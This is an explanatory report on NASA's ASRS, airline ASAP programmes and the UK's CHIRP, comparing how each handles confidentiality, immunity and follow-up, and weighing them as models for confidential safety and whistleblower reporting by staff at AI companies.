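# Airline ASAP programs and the UK's CHIRP as models for confidential AI safety reporting

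## Confidential reporting in aviation and what AI proposals borrow from it

In confidential safety reporting, people who work with a hazardous technology report errors and dangers to a trusted body, which keeps their names from anyone outside it. Civil aviation has run such schemes since the 1970s. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers often see a hazard before anyone else does, and many will keep quiet if they could lose their licence or job for speaking up.

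Employees of AI companies describe a similar problem. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who in 2024 risked nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", complaining that confidentiality agreements silenced them. Ordinary whistleblower law did not help because it protects people who report breaches of the law, and no law yet forbade the risks they feared.

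More recent accounts are consistent with this. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported on a study in which AI workers held back safety concerns because they feared damaging their reputations. In September 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a new internal process for reporting safety issues, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). A month later, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) argued that recent firings at OpenAI show the danger of leaving such matters to the companies. Koch co-founded an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers and co-wrote the article on Congress, so some of this evidence comes from an advocate.

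In confidential reporting, the body that receives a report knows who sent it but keeps the name from others. In anonymous reporting, nobody knows who sent the report, so nobody can contact the reporter with questions. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. De-identification means removing names and other details that would reveal the reporter. Just culture is the principle that organisations should not punish honest mistakes but should punish reckless or deliberate violations. Whistleblowing, the disclosure of suspected wrongdoing or danger at one's employer, overlaps with safety reporting, but the typical aviation report describes something more ordinary, such as a slip, a confusing procedure or a faulty instrument, and often involves the reporter's own mistake.

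### The crash that led to ASRS

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is the oldest of the aviation schemes discussed here and the one that people writing about AI know best. NASA, the US space agency, runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator.

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance while approaching Dulles Airport outside Washington. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a Virginia mountaintop, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts how crash investigators discovered that another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. According to Flight Safety Foundation, that crew reported the close call to their company, United Airlines, which shared the information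 with its own pilots. No system existed to pass it on to TWA.

CHIRP's *History of the Aviation Programmes* refers to "a number of" earlier near accidents that nobody had reported through the formal systems of the time, whereas NASA's account describes only one, which the crew did report. If NASA's account is right, the United crew spoke up and their employer acted, so the failure in 1974 was that the warning went no further than the company, not that fear of punishment kept the crew silent.

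The FAA started a voluntary reporting programme on 30 April 1975 but soon decided that it was the wrong body to receive the reports. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes the FAA's recognition that its "regulatory and enforcement roles would discourage the aviation community" from using the scheme. NASA had aviation expertise and no power to fine anyone. The two agencies signed an agreement that August, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976 with FAA funding. NASA's researchers designed it to be voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent.

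### What happens to an ASRS report

Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official with a commercial pilot's licence, describes an ordinary case in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* (2026). While flying in California, he briefly crossed the corner of some controlled airspace. Another radio call had drowned out the part of a transmission that distinguished "you are cleared" from "remain clear". The incident had no consequences, but he filed a report because the same overlap of radio calls could mislead another pilot in worse conditions.

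Anyone may file a report, on paper or online, and NASA provides separate forms for pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators. Airlines can also forward copies of reports from their internal schemes. Two analysts read each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. They look first for crimes and accidents, which the promise of confidentiality doesn't cover. NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA, without removing the names.

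Every form has an identification strip at the top with the reporter's name and contact details. While NASA holds the strip, an analyst can telephone the reporter to clear up a point. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the reporter and keeps no copy. The analysts delete anything else that might identify the reporter or other people mentioned, and NASA eventually destroys the original report. An ASRS report is therefore confidential at first and nearly anonymous by the end, because NASA no longer has a record of who wrote it. The FAA stated in its guidance on the scheme, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), that no breach of confidentiality had occurred under NASA's management.

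The returned strip has a second use. The FAA undertakes not to ask NASA for reports and not to use them in enforcement, crimes and accidents aside. But it may hear of the same event from somebody else, and then it can still open a case. At that point the pilot produces the strip as proof of filing. The FAA may still record a finding that the pilot broke a rule, but it will impose no fine and suspend no licence if all of the following hold:

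- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years
- the person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have.

This rule puts the principle of just culture into practice, with a deadline. Its protection is narrower than the word "immunity" suggests, because the waiver covers only FAA penalties and the guidance contains no matching promise from the reporter's employer. The waiver offers good protection to a pilot worried about the regulator, but one who mainly fears their employer has to rely on NASA to keep their name confidential.

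NASA has no authority to correct reported hazards, so it sends de-identified alerts to those who do. In 2023, after one such alert about a confusing stretch of taxiway at Los Angeles, the airport said it would enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway edge. NASA publishes other lessons in a public database and a monthly newsletter, *CALLBACK*.

By April 2026, ASRS had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts. It averaged about 400 reports a month at first and now generally receives more than 10,000. In February 2026, a quieter month, it received 8,846, just over half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots and only 260 from mechanics. These totals are good evidence that aviation staff trust the scheme enough to use it, but they do not measure how many crashes it has prevented, which NASA concedes is unknowable.

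### ASAP and CHIRP

An Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) operates inside a single company, under an agreement with the FAA and usually a union. Employees' reports go to an event review committee with representatives of the company, the employees and the FAA. If the committee accepts a report, the employee who filed it can generally expect corrective steps, such as extra training, instead of punishment.

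The Confidential Human Factors Incident Reporting Programme (CHIRP) is a British charity, independent of the airlines and the regulator, that takes reports from anyone in the industry. CHIRP knows the reporter's name but withholds it, and can raise the concern with the people able to fix it.

### What AI writers have proposed

Proposals for sharing AI incidents came before the interest in aviation. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) described an incentive problem in which a company that admits to a failure bears the embarrassment alone, while everybody gains from the lesson. It suggested that a trusted neutral third party sign a non-disclosure agreement with each AI developer, collect private accounts of incidents and anonymise them. Researchers would then search the pooled cases for patterns. The arrangement resembles NASA's role in ASRS, but the reporter whose identity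 is protected is the company developing the AI. The section on incident sharing cites cybersecurity and nuclear power as fields to learn from and does not mention an aviation scheme.

Aviation became the explicit model three years later. Shrishak (2023), in *How to Deal with an AI Near-Miss*, argued that existing catalogues of AI incidents depend on press coverage and so record harm only after it has happened. He wanted the developers, designers and deployers of AI systems to report near misses as well, and took aviation's voluntary, confidential and non-punitive approach as a guide. Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues, in a survey of early work on AI incident reporting, quote the four properties he thought such a system needs:

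- Reporting is voluntary. It would catch problems that fall outside any mandatory system for serious incidents.
- It is confidential, so the published report contains nothing that identifies the reporter. People can then explain why something failed, including when the cause was a human mistake.
- The reporter receives limited immunity from fines, along with a proof of submission that the database's keepers issue before they remove the identifying details.
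- The bureaucratic burden is low, with a simple form that takes little time.

Shrishak's proposal resembles ASRS even in giving reporters a receipt. He also wanted a trusted third party to keep the database, for much the same reason that the FAA chose NASA to run ASRS, but he thought regulators had to support it because a private body cannot exempt reporters from fines. This limits the idea, since immunity from fines attracts reporters only where a regulator can fine them and has some chance of finding out what they did.

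Stein-Perlman and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 51 people in which 76% strongly agreed, and another 20% somewhat agreed, that AI labs should report accidents and near misses to state bodies and to other labs. The survey statement covered reporting by companies and did not address whether individual engineers should have their own reporting channel.

A proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, came closer to that. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) asked Congress to set up a voluntary national AI Incident Reporting Hub, open to companies, researchers, civil society and the public. Reports would go to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets standards but does not enforce rules. The proposal names ASRS as an inspiration and compares NIST's position with NASA's. Contributors could reveal their identity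 only to the hub's staff. The hub would cost an estimated $10–25 million a year.

The hub would offer different incentives for reporting than ASRS does. Companies that contribute might get earlier or fuller access to the pooled data and earn some goodwill from enforcement agencies. Croxton and colleagues thought confidentiality was not enough for employees, and also wanted a legal ban on employer retaliation, along the lines of SB 1047, a California bill of the time. They had in mind reports that OpenAI was using non-disparagement agreements to keep staff quiet. Robusto later restated the plan in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. He again named ASRS, and this time listed whistleblowers among the hub's intended users.

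*Why We Need an AI Safety Hotline*, published in MIT Technology Review in September 2024, called for a telephone line. Koch's AI Whistleblower Initiative launched a similar service, "Third Opinion", in late 2024. People inside AI companies can use it to consult independent experts and can stay anonymous, as Koch explained in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Here the individual employee makes contact and receives advice, but advice to one worried person does not by itself produce an alert or a published lesson for other labs.

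*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws eight lessons from voluntary safety measures, four from aviation and four from nuclear power. It turns them into two recommendations for national regulators and five for industry consortia, including the Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI developers formed. The abstract concerns cooperation among firms, and the warning about the Dulles approach was lost at that level because it did not pass between airlines. The abstract does not mention a reporting scheme or a channel for individual staff.

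*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), from the state's expert working group, recommends a government-run system through which developers and users would report harm and other unexpected events after an AI model's release. It cites ASRS as an example of how confidentiality can encourage people to report. The report discusses disclosures by employees separately, in a chapter on whistleblower protection, and suggests that lawmakers consider extending protection beyond reports of lawbreaking. For example, a company might release a model without following its own safety policy, which may be dangerous but legal.

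In *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, James Higgins, a professor of aviation, imagines a report button on every AI interface. Customers could click it to send an unsafe output both to the company and to a joint body modelled on the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a group of industry, labour and government organisations that has pooled safety data since 1997. The button would gather a lot of information about AI products in use, but it would be of little help to an engineer troubled by something that happened before release.

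The newest plans also make organisations responsible for reporting. US Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers of the most advanced models to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents within seven days, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Members of the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would share information about security incidents. Cybersecurity Dive describes SAFE as the proposal of an alliance of more than 100 technology companies and other organisations. The comparison between SAFE and ASRS is Accascina's own. He thinks it is sound, but finds no public body in the plan that would fill NASA's role.

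Of these proposals, the Federation of American Scientists' hub, Robusto's restatement of it, and the California report name ASRS. The first two are versions of one plan, so there are two independent borrowings, plus Accascina's comparison. Shrishak's abstract refers to aviation's approach in general, and Higgins chose the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. No AI proposal found so far names CHIRP as its model, and ASAP appears in writing about AI mainly as a comparison. Any case for using either program in an AI lab therefore has to rest on how it works in aviation.

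AI proposals have also borrowed selectively from ASRS. They keep the neutral recipient and the protection of the reporter's name, but mostly replace the individual reporter with a company. ASRS reports usually come from someone who was in the cockpit or control tower. AI proposals tend to treat the equivalent person as a potential whistleblower who needs a law against retaliation, and seldom as a professional with an ordinary mistake to report. ASAP was built for professionals reporting such mistakes, and it includes the employer in the review of each report.

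## The case for reporting inside the company: how an airline ASAP works

American Airlines set up the first Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) for its pilots in 1994. Each ASAP is based on a voluntary memorandum of understanding. Any party may leave it at any time and for any reason, but reports already under review remain protected.

The FAA sets the terms in Advisory Circular 120-66C, *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), which replaced a version from 2002. In October 2026, the FAA's web page *Aviation Safety Action Program* still listed the circular as the guidance in force. The circular is not legally binding, but the FAA refuses agreements that depart from it, so programmes at different airlines follow much the same procedure.

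### One pilot's report

Suppose air traffic control clears a captain to climb to 10,000 feet and she reaches 10,400 before noticing. She has apparently broken a federal regulation. She files a report with her airline's ASAP manager, who logs it and sends it, with or without her name, to the three members of the event review committee before their next meeting. The FAA's member, a specially qualified inspector, may skip meetings about minor matters but must attend when a report involves a possible breach of regulations, as this one does.

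The committee first decides whether to accept the report. Since 2018, US law has presumed that a report qualifies unless the committee finds a reason to exclude it. The members can investigate and interview the captain. They decide by consensus, which the FAA takes to mean that every member finds the decision acceptable, even if some think another would be better. Their superiors are supposed to leave the decision to them. If the three members can't agree on a report that involves an apparent violation, the FAA member alone decides whether to accept it.

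Corrective action comes next, perhaps a simulator session or a talk with a training captain. It should not appear in the captain's personnel file or official training record. If she fails to complete it to the committee's satisfaction, the committee excludes her report and the FAA may investigate her. If she completes it, the committee writes to her and closes the case, and the FAA takes no action. A first officer on the same flight who filed no report is in a weaker position. The committee may invite him to report too, but if he doesn't, the inspector's colleagues at the FAA will hear about his part in the event.

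If the committee finds that a badly written checklist distracted the captain, the ASAP manager takes its recommendation to the head of the responsible department. The airline can adopt the recommendation, change it or decline it. If it declines, the manager must record the reason in the ASAP database, and the FAA and the union can ask to see the records.

### What ASAP protects and what it excludes

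The ASAP manager knows who sent each report, and at some companies is also the management member of the committee, an arrangement that the FAA permits but calls "not ideal". The committee must exclude reports that involve:

- any of the "Big Five", which are criminal activity, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol and intentional falsification
- reckless conduct, meaning gross disregard for safety or deliberate indifference to it
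- intentional conduct, meaning that the person knew they were breaking a rule (with a narrow exception for pilots in an emergency)
- something the employee did outside the scope of their job.

It may also exclude a repeat of a mistake that it has already dealt with.

The consequences of exclusion depend on the reason for it. In a Big Five case, the FAA may use the whole report as evidence, and the company may use it to discipline the employee. In other excluded cases, the FAA may take only basic facts from the report, such as the date, the flight number and the apparent violation, and has to gather its own evidence.

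The captain's protection also depends on whether anyone else knew of her error. If all the evidence comes from her report, it is a sole-source report, and the committee can't hold lateness against her. If a controller also saw the error on radar, the report is not sole-source. The FAA still takes no action against her once the committee has accepted the report, but the airline may discipline her using what it learned independently. Conklin (2024), an aviation lawyer, writes in *Voluntary Aerospace Safety Reports & Employee Discipline* that employers typically don't punish people over accepted reports, but keep the right to do so unless they have agreed otherwise with the union.

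ASAP thus gives stronger protection against the regulator than against the employer. Some unions want NASA's ASRS as a backup. *Speaking Up (Expanded Version)* (Rosenkrans, 2008) reports that the Association of Flight Attendants supported ASAPs on condition that each report also went to NASA within 10 days. This would typically protect the reporter from FAA penalties if the ASAP committee turned the report down.

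Federal law also lets the FAA withhold ASAP information from the public, though a report loses this protection if the committee rejects it. The rule governs what the FAA releases, and the circular does not rule out a court ordering an airline to hand over its reports in a lawsuit. A lab copying the scheme would need legal advice on that point before telling staff that their reports were safe.

### Results at the airlines

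The fullest outside examination of ASAP is a 2009 audit by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action Program*. In January 2009, 73 airlines took part under 172 agreements: 66 with pilots, 44 with dispatchers, 43 with mechanics, 14 with flight attendants and 5 with other groups. Airlines also passed many ASAP reports on to NASA's ASRS. In its reply to the auditors, the FAA estimated that these made up at least 60% of the reports ASRS received from airline employees.

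These figures show that staff used the programmes, but not how many reports revealed something new. The share of sole-source reports would be a better measure, but the audit does not give it.

There are good individual examples, however. In one that Rosenkrans describes, three flight attendants reported within three weeks that they had been standing during landing when they should have been strapped into their seats. The committee noticed that all three incidents had happened on the same route in much the same circumstances. It alerted the airline's safety division, which found that company procedures were a primary cause and corrected them. John Woodring, an FAA cabin safety inspector, thought that without ASAP the company would have blamed and disciplined the flight attendants.

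At Alaska Airlines, about 2,700 flight attendants filed 200 reports in their programme's first year. A manager there said the programme led to frequent changes to procedures and the flight attendants' manual, and that supervisors had seen crews follow written procedures more closely. Woodring and the manager both helped run such programmes, so they had reason to view them favourably. The case of the standing flight attendants is still convincing, because the committee found a pattern that no single report would have revealed.

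The Inspector General was more critical. The audit began with a complaint about the death of a contract mechanic in El Paso, Texas, on 16 January 2006. The mechanic died while looking for an oil leak as two pilots ran the engine. The pilots filed an ASAP report within 24 hours, and the committee accepted it. When another FAA inspector complained in confidence about the decision, the committee's FAA member, who had previously flown for the pilots' airline, passed the complaint to the airline and the union. The pilots received warning letters.

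The auditors argued that ASAP should not accept accidents, since federal investigators already examine them. The FAA replied that pilots might be more candid in a report written within a day than in an interview with an investigator. The 2020 circular still does not list accidents among its exclusions, so the FAA seems to have kept its position. The conflict of interest is harder to defend, and it matters for any program modeled on ASAP, because the scheme relies on the outsider being independent of the company.

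The Inspector General's office also found that most reports led to little change. One airline's employees filed 310 in a single quarter, and the FAA's summary for that quarter listed three safety improvements and did not describe the other reports. Altitude errors and missed checklist items came up quarter after quarter. Three improvements may be reasonable, since many reports were probably trivial or led only to a talk with the pilot. But each airline kept its own data and the FAA did not analyse reports nationally, so a hazard that looked minor at one airline could be common across the industry without anyone noticing. In 1974 the warning about the approach to Dulles had also stayed inside United Airlines. The FAA has since required more uniform quarterly summaries, which its inspectors can view on an internal site.

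The audit repeats a common complaint that ASAP is an amnesty. It cites FAA surveys in which 50% of respondents in 2005, 16% in 2006 and 25% in 2007 said that outsiders saw it as a "get out of jail free" giveaway. The samples were tiny, and the 25% was one person out of four. The same surveys asked whether companies had failed to carry out a committee's recommendations. Four of 10 respondents said yes in 2005, four of 12 in 2006 and none of four in 2007. These samples are too small to establish a rate, but they show that airlines do use their right to decline recommendations.

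The most serious failures came from labour disputes. Pilots at Delta, American, Comair and US Airways left their programmes in the years before the audit. At Delta, the union objected when the airline interviewed pilots who had filed reports and gave them extra flight checks. Managers considered the checks training, but many pilots saw them as punishment. At American, where ASAP began, the airline and the union could not agree on how far to limit discipline when the company had learned of an event from another source. Delta's pilots returned in January 2009, after two years, at the FAA's urging. US Airways had also restored its programme by the time of the audit, and American was doing so. A voluntary scheme can collapse when employees stop believing the employer's promise, even after more than a decade of use.

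Other countries have been slow to adopt ASAP. In December 2025 the Pan American Regional Aviation Safety Team told a meeting of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, that adoption of such programmes "remains limited globally" (*Aviation Safety Action Programme Initiative for the Asia Pacific Region*, 2025). The team was promoting ASAP to Asian regulators and had just begun a pilot project with one country, an airline and its employees. It said newcomers need laws that allow non-punitive reporting, a commitment from top management, and safety departments run by the employee groups. AI labs would have to build most of this from scratch.

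### Why a lab might want one

The best argument for an ASAP in an AI lab is that reports would reach people who can fix the problem. An outside body such as NASA can send an alert but can't make anyone act on it. An ASAP committee can interview the engineer, examine the system involved, recommend a change and later check whether it worked.

An internal program can also keep the details of a report. ASRS removes anything that might identify a reporter. In an AI lab, that could mean removing the name of the model, the date of the training run and the exact fault, since these may identify the only team that worked on it. But engineers need those details to fix the fault. A committee inside the company can use them without publishing them, and a lab worried about its trade secrets would find this easier to accept than sending reports elsewhere.

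Most companies can already take reports from their own staff. ASAP is worth copying because it adds someone from outside the company, who sees the reports and learns which recommendations the company rejected. An internal hotline alone would lack this. In aviation, the outsider also makes the final decision on whether to accept a report of an apparent violation.

### An illustration: the skipped safety test

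Before staff at a hypothetical lab may use a new model, the lab's policy requires an engineer to test whether it could help somebody make a biological weapon. The lab has an ASAP-style committee with a manager, a staff representative and an outside expert.

In the first version, the engineer skips the test by mistake. The dashboard shows a green tick left over from the previous model, and she thinks it applies to the new one. Two days later she realises her mistake and files a report. The committee accepts it because she broke the rule unintentionally. The lab runs the test at once. The engineer goes over the release procedure with a colleague, and nothing goes into her personnel file. The committee also recommends that the software block a release until it has a result for that exact model. If the lab refuses, it must write down why, and the outside expert can read the reason. No one has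 to become a whistleblower, and without the report the lab might never have learned that its dashboard was misleading.

In the second version, the engineer's manager orders her to skip the test because it would delay the launch by a week. She objects, then complies, and later reports it. The scheme works badly here. The manager broke the rule on purpose, and strictly speaking the engineer did too, so under the FAA's rules the committee would have to exclude the report. At an airline, the FAA member would then pass the basic facts to an FAA office with the power to investigate. A lab's outside expert couldn't do the same unless a law had given some agency the job of investigating.

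Her protection would also be weak. Except in Big Five cases, the FAA's rules forbid a company to base discipline on the contents of a report, even one excluded from the program. But the manager doesn't need to read the report to know who objected to his order. And the company fills one of the three seats on the committee, and may have wanted the launch on time as much as he did.

ASAP is built for mistakes by individual employees. It depends on the company wanting to know about the mistake, which is plausible when an engineer made it and much less so when the company's leaders made the decision themselves. Many of the concerns that AI employees have raised in public, including those in the 2024 open letter, are closer to concerns about leaders' decisions.

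### Licences and unions

The ASAP model may not work at AI companies, even for honest mistakes. Pilots have a reason to report their errors, because the FAA could otherwise suspend their licences. AI engineers don't need a licence to work, so no regulator can offer them the same protection.

Rosenkrans reports that flight attendants have historically worried more about discipline from their employer than about the FAA. Candace Kolander of the Association of Flight Attendants said that, unlike pilots, they "don't have that big question of a violation hanging over their heads". They still joined ASAPs, partly because supervisors had disciplined some of them for handling passengers too firmly when safety was at stake. Lab employees are in a similar position, and a credible promise from the employer might be enough to get them to report.

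A lab's promise would have to be wider than ASAP's, though. An airline may still punish a pilot for something it discovered independently. A lab could discover a great deal that way because its computers log much of what engineers do, so few reports would be sole-source. It would need to promise not to punish any mistake described in an accepted report, even if it also learned of the mistake another way. American Airlines and its pilots disagreed over this kind of limit, so a lab would do better to settle the wording before the first report arrives.

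Boeing's engineers are an even closer comparison because they design and build aircraft rather than fly them. In January 2024, their union, SPEEA, proposed an ASAP with seats for Boeing, the union and the FAA. Two of the union's staff, Plunkett and Anderson (2024), gave its side of the argument in a memo, *Status report*. They said that employees doubted the anonymity of Boeing's internal reporting system and that the company's counterproposal would "severely restrict the program".

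By August 2026 Boeing had moved partway towards an ASAP. SPEEA's *2026 Prof and Tech Contract Summary* (2026) described an offer that included a committee "similar to" an ASAP, where members could raise safety issues without fear of reprisal. Only Boeing and the union would take part, without the regulator. Members rejected that offer, and KIRO 7's *SPEEA members approve Boeing contracts with 10% raises after rejecting earlier offer* (2026) reported that they ratified new contracts on 1 October. The proposed committee is evidence of what a large engineering company was prepared to discuss, not of a working scheme. It suggests that engineers see value in an ASAP even without a pilot's licence at stake, and that negotiators may give up the regulator's seat first.

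Few AI lab staff belong to a union that could fill the employee seat on the committee, but the FAA requires only itself and the company to take part and lists a union as optional. A representative of an employee group can take the seat instead, and an outside organisation can help run the programme, as the Air Charter Safety Foundation does for some operators. Lab employees could elect a colleague to the committee.

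That colleague would have much less power than a union official. When Delta's pilots thought the airline was punishing people for their reports, their union could end the programme, and the FAA pressed for its return. An elected engineer who objected to the lab's conduct could resign from the committee, but might have to keep working for the managers she had accused. Barring the lab from dismissing her during her term would help, as would letting staff vote to suspend the scheme. But neither would give her a union's independent income, lawyers and bargaining power, so the outside member would have to do more to protect reporters.

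## The case for an independent body: how CHIRP works

An ASAP gives the employer a seat on the committee that reviews each report, whereas CHIRP gives the employer no seat and never tells it who reported. CHIRP began in 1982 as a research project at the Royal Air Force Institute of Aviation Medicine. The institute's commandant and two senior officers of the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the UK regulator, started it and modelled it on NASA's ASRS. It opened to air traffic controllers in 1986, after several professional bodies requested it.

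In 1994 the Guild of Air Pilots and Air Navigators reviewed the scheme. By then, according to CHIRP, technical failures caused very few accidents, but the accident rate from human factors, such as fatigue or poor communication, had barely changed. The guild wanted the scheme restructured so that it could do more to get problems fixed. A charitable company took over the scheme in November 1996 and extended it to engineers in 1997, cabin crew in 2001, shipping in 2003 and drone operators in 2019.

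In 2021, CHIRP also began taking reports of bullying, harassment, discrimination and victimisation, reasoning that these can affect how safely people work. Its staff have no expertise in investigating such cases. They log the reports and pass them to the CAA without identifying details.

### From report to newsletter

People submit reports through CHIRP's website or an app and must give a personal email address. CHIRP does not normally accept anonymous reports. The Civil Aviation Authority's circular *Confidential Human Factors Incident Reporting Programme (CHIRP)* (2024) explains that staff could not ask an anonymous reporter for missing information or tell them how the problem was dealt with.

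According to CHIRP's *What we do*, staff acknowledge the report, give it a reference number and discuss it with the reporter by email, letter or telephone. They need the reporter's consent before they take the concern to the organisation that can fix it. They leave out anything that would identify the reporter, and later pass the organisation's answer back to them.

CHIRP says in its answers to common questions that only the staff member handling a report knows who sent it. An advisory board of volunteer specialists sees a de-identified version and advises on the problem and on CHIRP's comments. If the reporter agrees, CHIRP then publishes the report in its newsletter, FEEDBACK, with those comments and the organisation's reply. Finally, it deletes the reporter's personal details. CHIRP can't contact the reporter after that, but the reporter can still ask about the case by quoting the reference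 number.

### What CHIRP cannot do

CHIRP offers confidentiality but no immunity. The Civil Aviation Authority's circular has no equivalent to the FAA's waiver of penalties for people who report to ASRS. If a pilot tells CHIRP about breaking a rule and the regulator hears of the event from someone else, the circular gives the pilot no protection for having reported it.

CHIRP also cannot compel an answer or order a change. In one maritime case that CHIRP describes, a bystander sent a photograph of a crew member cleaning a superyacht's windows without a safety harness, about 10 metres above a concrete jetty. CHIRP asked the port to intervene, but it did nothing. CHIRP then contacted the yacht's flag state, the country where the owner had registered it, which had the power to give orders. The flag state had the crew member brought to safety and ordered an audit of the vessel.

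CHIRP supplements other reporting. CHIRP's *Aviation Programme* page advises people to try their employer's scheme first, because the employer can respond faster without an intermediary. The law still requires them to report accidents and certain other events to the authorities, and a report to CHIRP does not meet that requirement. CHIRP is meant for people who fear retribution, who have tried the normal channels without success, or who have a lesson to share from something too minor for a formal report. It does not take up disputes about pay and conditions or personality clashes.

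### Results

CHIRP's *Annual Report 2024/25* (2025) lists 477 aviation reports, of which staff raised 69 with companies or regulators. Some reporters only want information, and CHIRP needs consent to go further, so the share it did not raise is not a failure rate. In the previous year, staff accepted 489 reports and rated 35 as important enough to take up individually as a priority, according to the *Aviation Programme Report for FY2023-24* (2024). Cabin crew sent 317 of the 489, and many only wanted to know whether their rosters were legal.

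Use of CHIRP has fallen. It accepted an average of 797 aviation reports a year between 2014 and 2019. Reports from airline pilots and other commercial flight crew dropped from 98 in 2023/24 to 52 in 2024/25, and CHIRP does not yet know whether to be "concerned or reassured". Pilots may trust their companies' schemes more, or they may have forgotten about CHIRP. The pilots who did report often expressed distrust of management, and some were afraid to use their company's system.

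The best evidence in CHIRP's favour comes from individual cases. One report described ground staff trying to declare boarding complete while cabin crew were still managing a queue of passengers between the aircraft door and the galley. CHIRP contacted the company, which changed its boarding policy. CHIRP has also begun to track changes that follow from particular reports, and had three by the end of the year:

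- One operator gave crews more time between reporting for duty and departure, because delays in the terminal were putting them under pressure.
- Another recognised that crews dealing with delays might feel pressured by a call from the company's duty pilot.
- A third took remedial action after an aircraft flew with entries in its technical log that engineers should have closed first.

In another maritime case, an officer on a large container ship reported that the locks holding its containers in place were no longer fit for use. The ship had lost several hundred containers overboard a few years earlier, and complaints through the company's internal system had achieved nothing. After CHIRP became involved, the company replaced about 1,000 locks. An outside body exists for cases like this, where the employer already knew about the hazard and had not acted.

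All these accounts come from CHIRP itself, and they are hard to check because confidentiality keeps the companies unnamed. An independent review took place between September and December 2014. According to Aerossurance's *CHIRP*, Peter Hunt, a former British Airways captain and former head of a CAA division, led a panel of three airline managers, a manager from Gatwick Airport and the chief executive of a microlight flying association. The panel reportedly consulted widely and made 13 recommendations.

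The panel "strongly" recommended that the aviation programme continue broadly unchanged, and that CHIRP protect its reputation for confidentiality and keep its way of handling reports. It also wanted better analysis of the stored data, quicker exchanges with the CAA about outcomes, and an extension to security staff, ground handlers and air displays. The review is good evidence that experienced people in the industry valued CHIRP, but weaker evidence that CHIRP prevents accidents. Most of the panel also worked for companies that CHIRP might have to challenge.

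### Does the regulator's money matter?

The CAA pays for the whole aviation programme, with a grant of £279,508 in 2024/25. It also nominates one of the charity's trustees, and CHIRP sends it monthly reports on the subjects people have raised. In 2023/24, CHIRP gave the CAA 17 assessments of named organisations, including British Airways and Heathrow Airport, covering their safety performance and their responses to CHIRP's enquiries.

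In its defence, CHIRP points out that the CAA has no access to its computer systems and receives only de-identified information. CHIRP also says that donors have no part in its strategic or operational decisions, which is hard to reconcile with having a CAA nominee on the board that sets its strategy. But the nominee is one of 12 trustees, and a regulator also funds NASA's ASRS.

The separation protects reporters' names well. It helps less if the hazard is the regulator's fault, because CHIRP would then have to criticise the only funder of its aviation work. But closeness to the CAA probably gives CHIRP some of its influence, because an airline has a reason to answer CHIRP's letters if the regulator will hear how it responded.

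Charitable grants are an alternative to government funding, and CHIRP's maritime programme has relied on them since its government funding ended in 2012. This avoids dependence on a regulator, but staff have to find new grants when the old ones run out.

### What an AI lab's staff would gain

No source found so far proposes a CHIRP for AI labs, so the case for one rests on how CHIRP works in aviation and shipping. The best argument is that it could help employees who trust neither their employer nor the government. In the earlier example, a manager orders an engineer to skip the biological-weapons test. An ASAP-style committee would have to exclude her report because she broke the rule on purpose. CHIRP has no such exclusion, and pilots' reports to it are often about company policies and relations with management. An AI version could take her report, keep her name from the lab and the government,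 and approach the lab only if she agreed.

An independent body could also spot patterns across companies. Suppose three labs use the same testing software, and one engineer at each lab notices it showing a green tick left over from an older model's test. Each lab might treat this as an isolated mistake. A body that received all three reports could warn everyone who uses the software.

An independent body need not be expensive. CHIRP's aviation programme spent £269,256 in 2024/25, while the Federation of American Scientists estimated that its AI hub would cost $10–25 million a year. CHIRP's programme had the equivalent of 2.2 full-time staff in 2023/24, but it relies heavily on volunteer specialists. In AI, many of the people qualified to judge a report would work for the lab concerned or one of its rivals, so an advisory board would need strict rules about who sees what.

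### Six people and one test

Removing a pilot's name from a report protects the pilot because thousands of others fly similar routes, but AI teams can be tiny. If only six people ran a biological-weapons test, a manager who reads a de-identified report about it has a one-in-six chance of naming the author by guessing at random.

But managers base their guesses on what they know about each person. Suppose one of the six objected to skipping the test, and the manager thinks she is ten times as likely to have reported it as each of the other five. The manager would then put the chance that she wrote the report at 10 in 15, or two-thirds. She may suffer for the report even if she didn't write it.

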